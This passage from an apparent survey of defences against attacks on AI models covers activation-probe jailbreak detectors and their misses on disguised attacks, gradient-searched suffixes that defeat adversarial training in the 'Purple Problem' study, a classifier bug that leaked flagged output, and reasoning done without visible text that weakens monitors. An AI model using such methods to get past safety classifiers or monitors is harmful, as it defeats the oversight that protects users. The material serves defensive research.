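| Harmless short questions about security | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
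| Attacks in long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe does about as well overall as a full language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But it wrongly flags 7,000 of every million ordinary short prompts, far too many to refuse when real attacks are rare. So Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error than either model alone, although the error bars are wide.

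The last row of the table matters most for security. The probe missed over two fifths of the disguised attacks, even though each had been rewritten only once, without feedback on whether the disguise had worked. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A probe that uses this little compute is useful for noticing common misuse, but a determined attacker will often get past it.

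Developers also want to monitor activations for misbehaviour by the model itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that one of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read only what a model writes may therefore catch less. Lindsey considers this a reason to quickly improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

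### The Purple Problem

Most tests of jailbreak defences combine two problems, deciding what counts as harmful and stopping the model from producing it. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, removed the first problem by counting an output as unsafe only if it contains the word "purple". They used ChatGPT to write 3,552 questions that tend to draw out the word, then tried to stop three language models of about 7 billion parameters from using it.

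Before training for this task, the models avoided the word "purple" in only 11% to 15% of their answers. After the better of two standard training methods, they avoided it on every test question. Kim and colleagues then used each model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that, when added to a question, would make the model use the word again. With these strings added, the trained models avoided "purple" at most 3.5% of the time.

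Kim and colleagues used adversarial training, training the models further on questions with ten of these strings attached. The retrained models resisted ten new strings every time, but those strings came from a search against the earlier version. When the researchers repeated the search against the retrained models, the rate at which the models avoided "purple" fell to 8.7%, 0% and 7.7%.

The training made the search harder. For one model, the search originally took 100 steps to find a working string of 20 tokens. After ordinary training it took at least 500 steps and 100 tokens, and after adversarial training 2,300 steps and 300 tokens. A 23-fold increase in steps helps against an attacker with a small budget, but is a modest obstacle to one who can run the search on a rented computer.

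Defences that alter the prompt did no better. Having ChatGPT paraphrase each question stopped nearly all the original attacks, but it failed against attacks designed to account for the paraphrasing.

Here, a short program can enforce the rule perfectly by searching each answer for the word "purple" and withholding any answer that contains it. This works even against attacks nobody anticipated, because every successful attack must produce that word. Adversarial training has to make a complicated function follow the rule on every prompt, and it did not do so reliably even for a rule this simple.

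The advantage shrinks when nobody can define the forbidden output exactly. A filter for dangerous instructions is a learned classifier, and an attacker can aim for a harmful answer that the filter classifies as harmless. Ball and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which no efficient filter can detect the harm. Kim and colleagues found that simple output filters nearly solve several existing safety benchmarks, which they regard as a sign that the benchmarks define harm too simply.

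An output check also depends on the software around it. During tests of Anthropic's prototype, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

### Retraining on detected attacks

Developers can also use the attacks a detector catches as training examples to improve the model or the detector, without having to guess in advance what attackers will try. In The Purple Problem, training on ten examples was enough to protect the models against other strings from the same search, but not against a fresh search on the retrained models. Quick retraining therefore helps most when attackers share or reuse a method, and when finding a new one takes them longer than retraining takes the developer.

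Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged during the public trial so that participants could attack a fixed target. Anthropic says that in real use it could watch for people who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if it found a vulnerability. The trial did not measure how well this would work. Such monitoring would plausibly have helped, since all four people who completed the trial needed more than five days, and their earlier failures would probably have given some warning.

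The detector cannot supply examples of attacks it misses, so retraining only on what it flags could leave the most serious gaps open. Developers can look for those gaps themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated attacker for its classifiers and compared it with the bug bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. In October the company said it had met its goal of matching or exceeding what all the bounty participants together could find. Attackers can automate their search too, but the developer can search first and without being flagged.

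### More reasoning before the answer

A model can also resist attacks better by using more computation on each prompt. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering. Attacks of many kinds became less successful, and in many cases the success rate approached zero, though there were important exceptions. The models gained this robustness without adversarial training for these tasks.

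McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that images altered to fool a different model also succeeded 46% of the time against a version of o1 that could read images. At the largest amount of reasoning that Zaremba and colleagues tried, they still succeeded 39% of the time. McDonald and colleagues suggest that a model can reason its way out of an attack only if it perceives the attacked input well enough to follow instructions about it.

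The researchers tested this on three related image-reading models that had received little, moderate and extensive adversarial training, respectively. Each picture contained a written insult, and the attacker adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat it. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the insult.

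| Adversarial training | Attacker's loss without the instruction | Attacker's loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Moderate | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model that was already the most robust. The results are averages of two runs after 300 attack steps, and the models differ in more than the amount of adversarial training. In a separate experiment, McDonald and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model. Longer reasoning added little robustness until they adversarially trained the part that processes images.

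For attacks on images, then, reasoning seems to add to the benefit of adversarial training but cannot replace it. The simple calculation assumed two independent layers, but here better training also makes the second layer work better. This suggests that developers should not weaken a model's training just because the model can now think for longer.

### What should follow a flag

Detection protects a system only if a person or program acts on what it flags. *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists automated safeguards and human review as possible responses, and warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. The right response depends on how quickly someone has to decide and how much harm a mistake would do.

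Refusal suits a chatbot because a user who is wrongly refused can usually rephrase the question. It prevents the immediate harm, but the attacker learns that the attempt failed, which helps with the next one. Human review takes longer, but reviewers can use information that the detector lacks, such as the user's earlier conversations. It suits an AI agent that is about to make a large payment, because the payment can wait. At a flag rate of 0.05%, a service with a million exchanges a day would have 500 to review. Suspension makes repeated attempts harder, but it should normally follow a pattern of flags or a review, because suspending users after a single flag would often lock out ordinary users.

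Refusing to classify an input can be harmful when the system has to act. When a detector rejects a driverless car's camera image, the car is still moving, and at 100 km/h it covers about 28 metres every second. Braking hard on a motorway may be more dangerous than the altered road sign that set off the detector. The standard definition of success for a detector treats abstaining on an attacked input as always acceptable, so it does not fit this case.

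One alternative is to fall back on a simpler system. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) mention earlier work in which a program checks a network's output against safety rules and lets conventional software take over if the output breaks them. No such rules exist for images, so they propose accepting an answer only if it provably stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of the original. On a small digit classifier, this check rejected 95% to 100% of adversarial examples from three attacks, along with 3% of correctly classified digits. The attacks did not take the check into account, and an attacker who did could push the image farther past the classifier's decision boundary.

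A false-alarm rate of 3% would be a problem in a car, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would set off nearly one false alarm every second. The car could ignore isolated alarms, but successive pictures look alike, so false alarms would tend to come in runs. The backup must therefore be able to drive safely for a while, for example by relying on other sensors and slowing down gradually.

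An attacker may also want to trigger the detector. Someone who cannot make a car misread a sign might still be able to make its detector flag the sign as an attack, and could stop traffic that way. Where abstaining causes serious problems, the developer has to defend the detector against false alarms as well as missed attacks, and the model still needs to be robust enough to keep working when the detector's result is uncertain.
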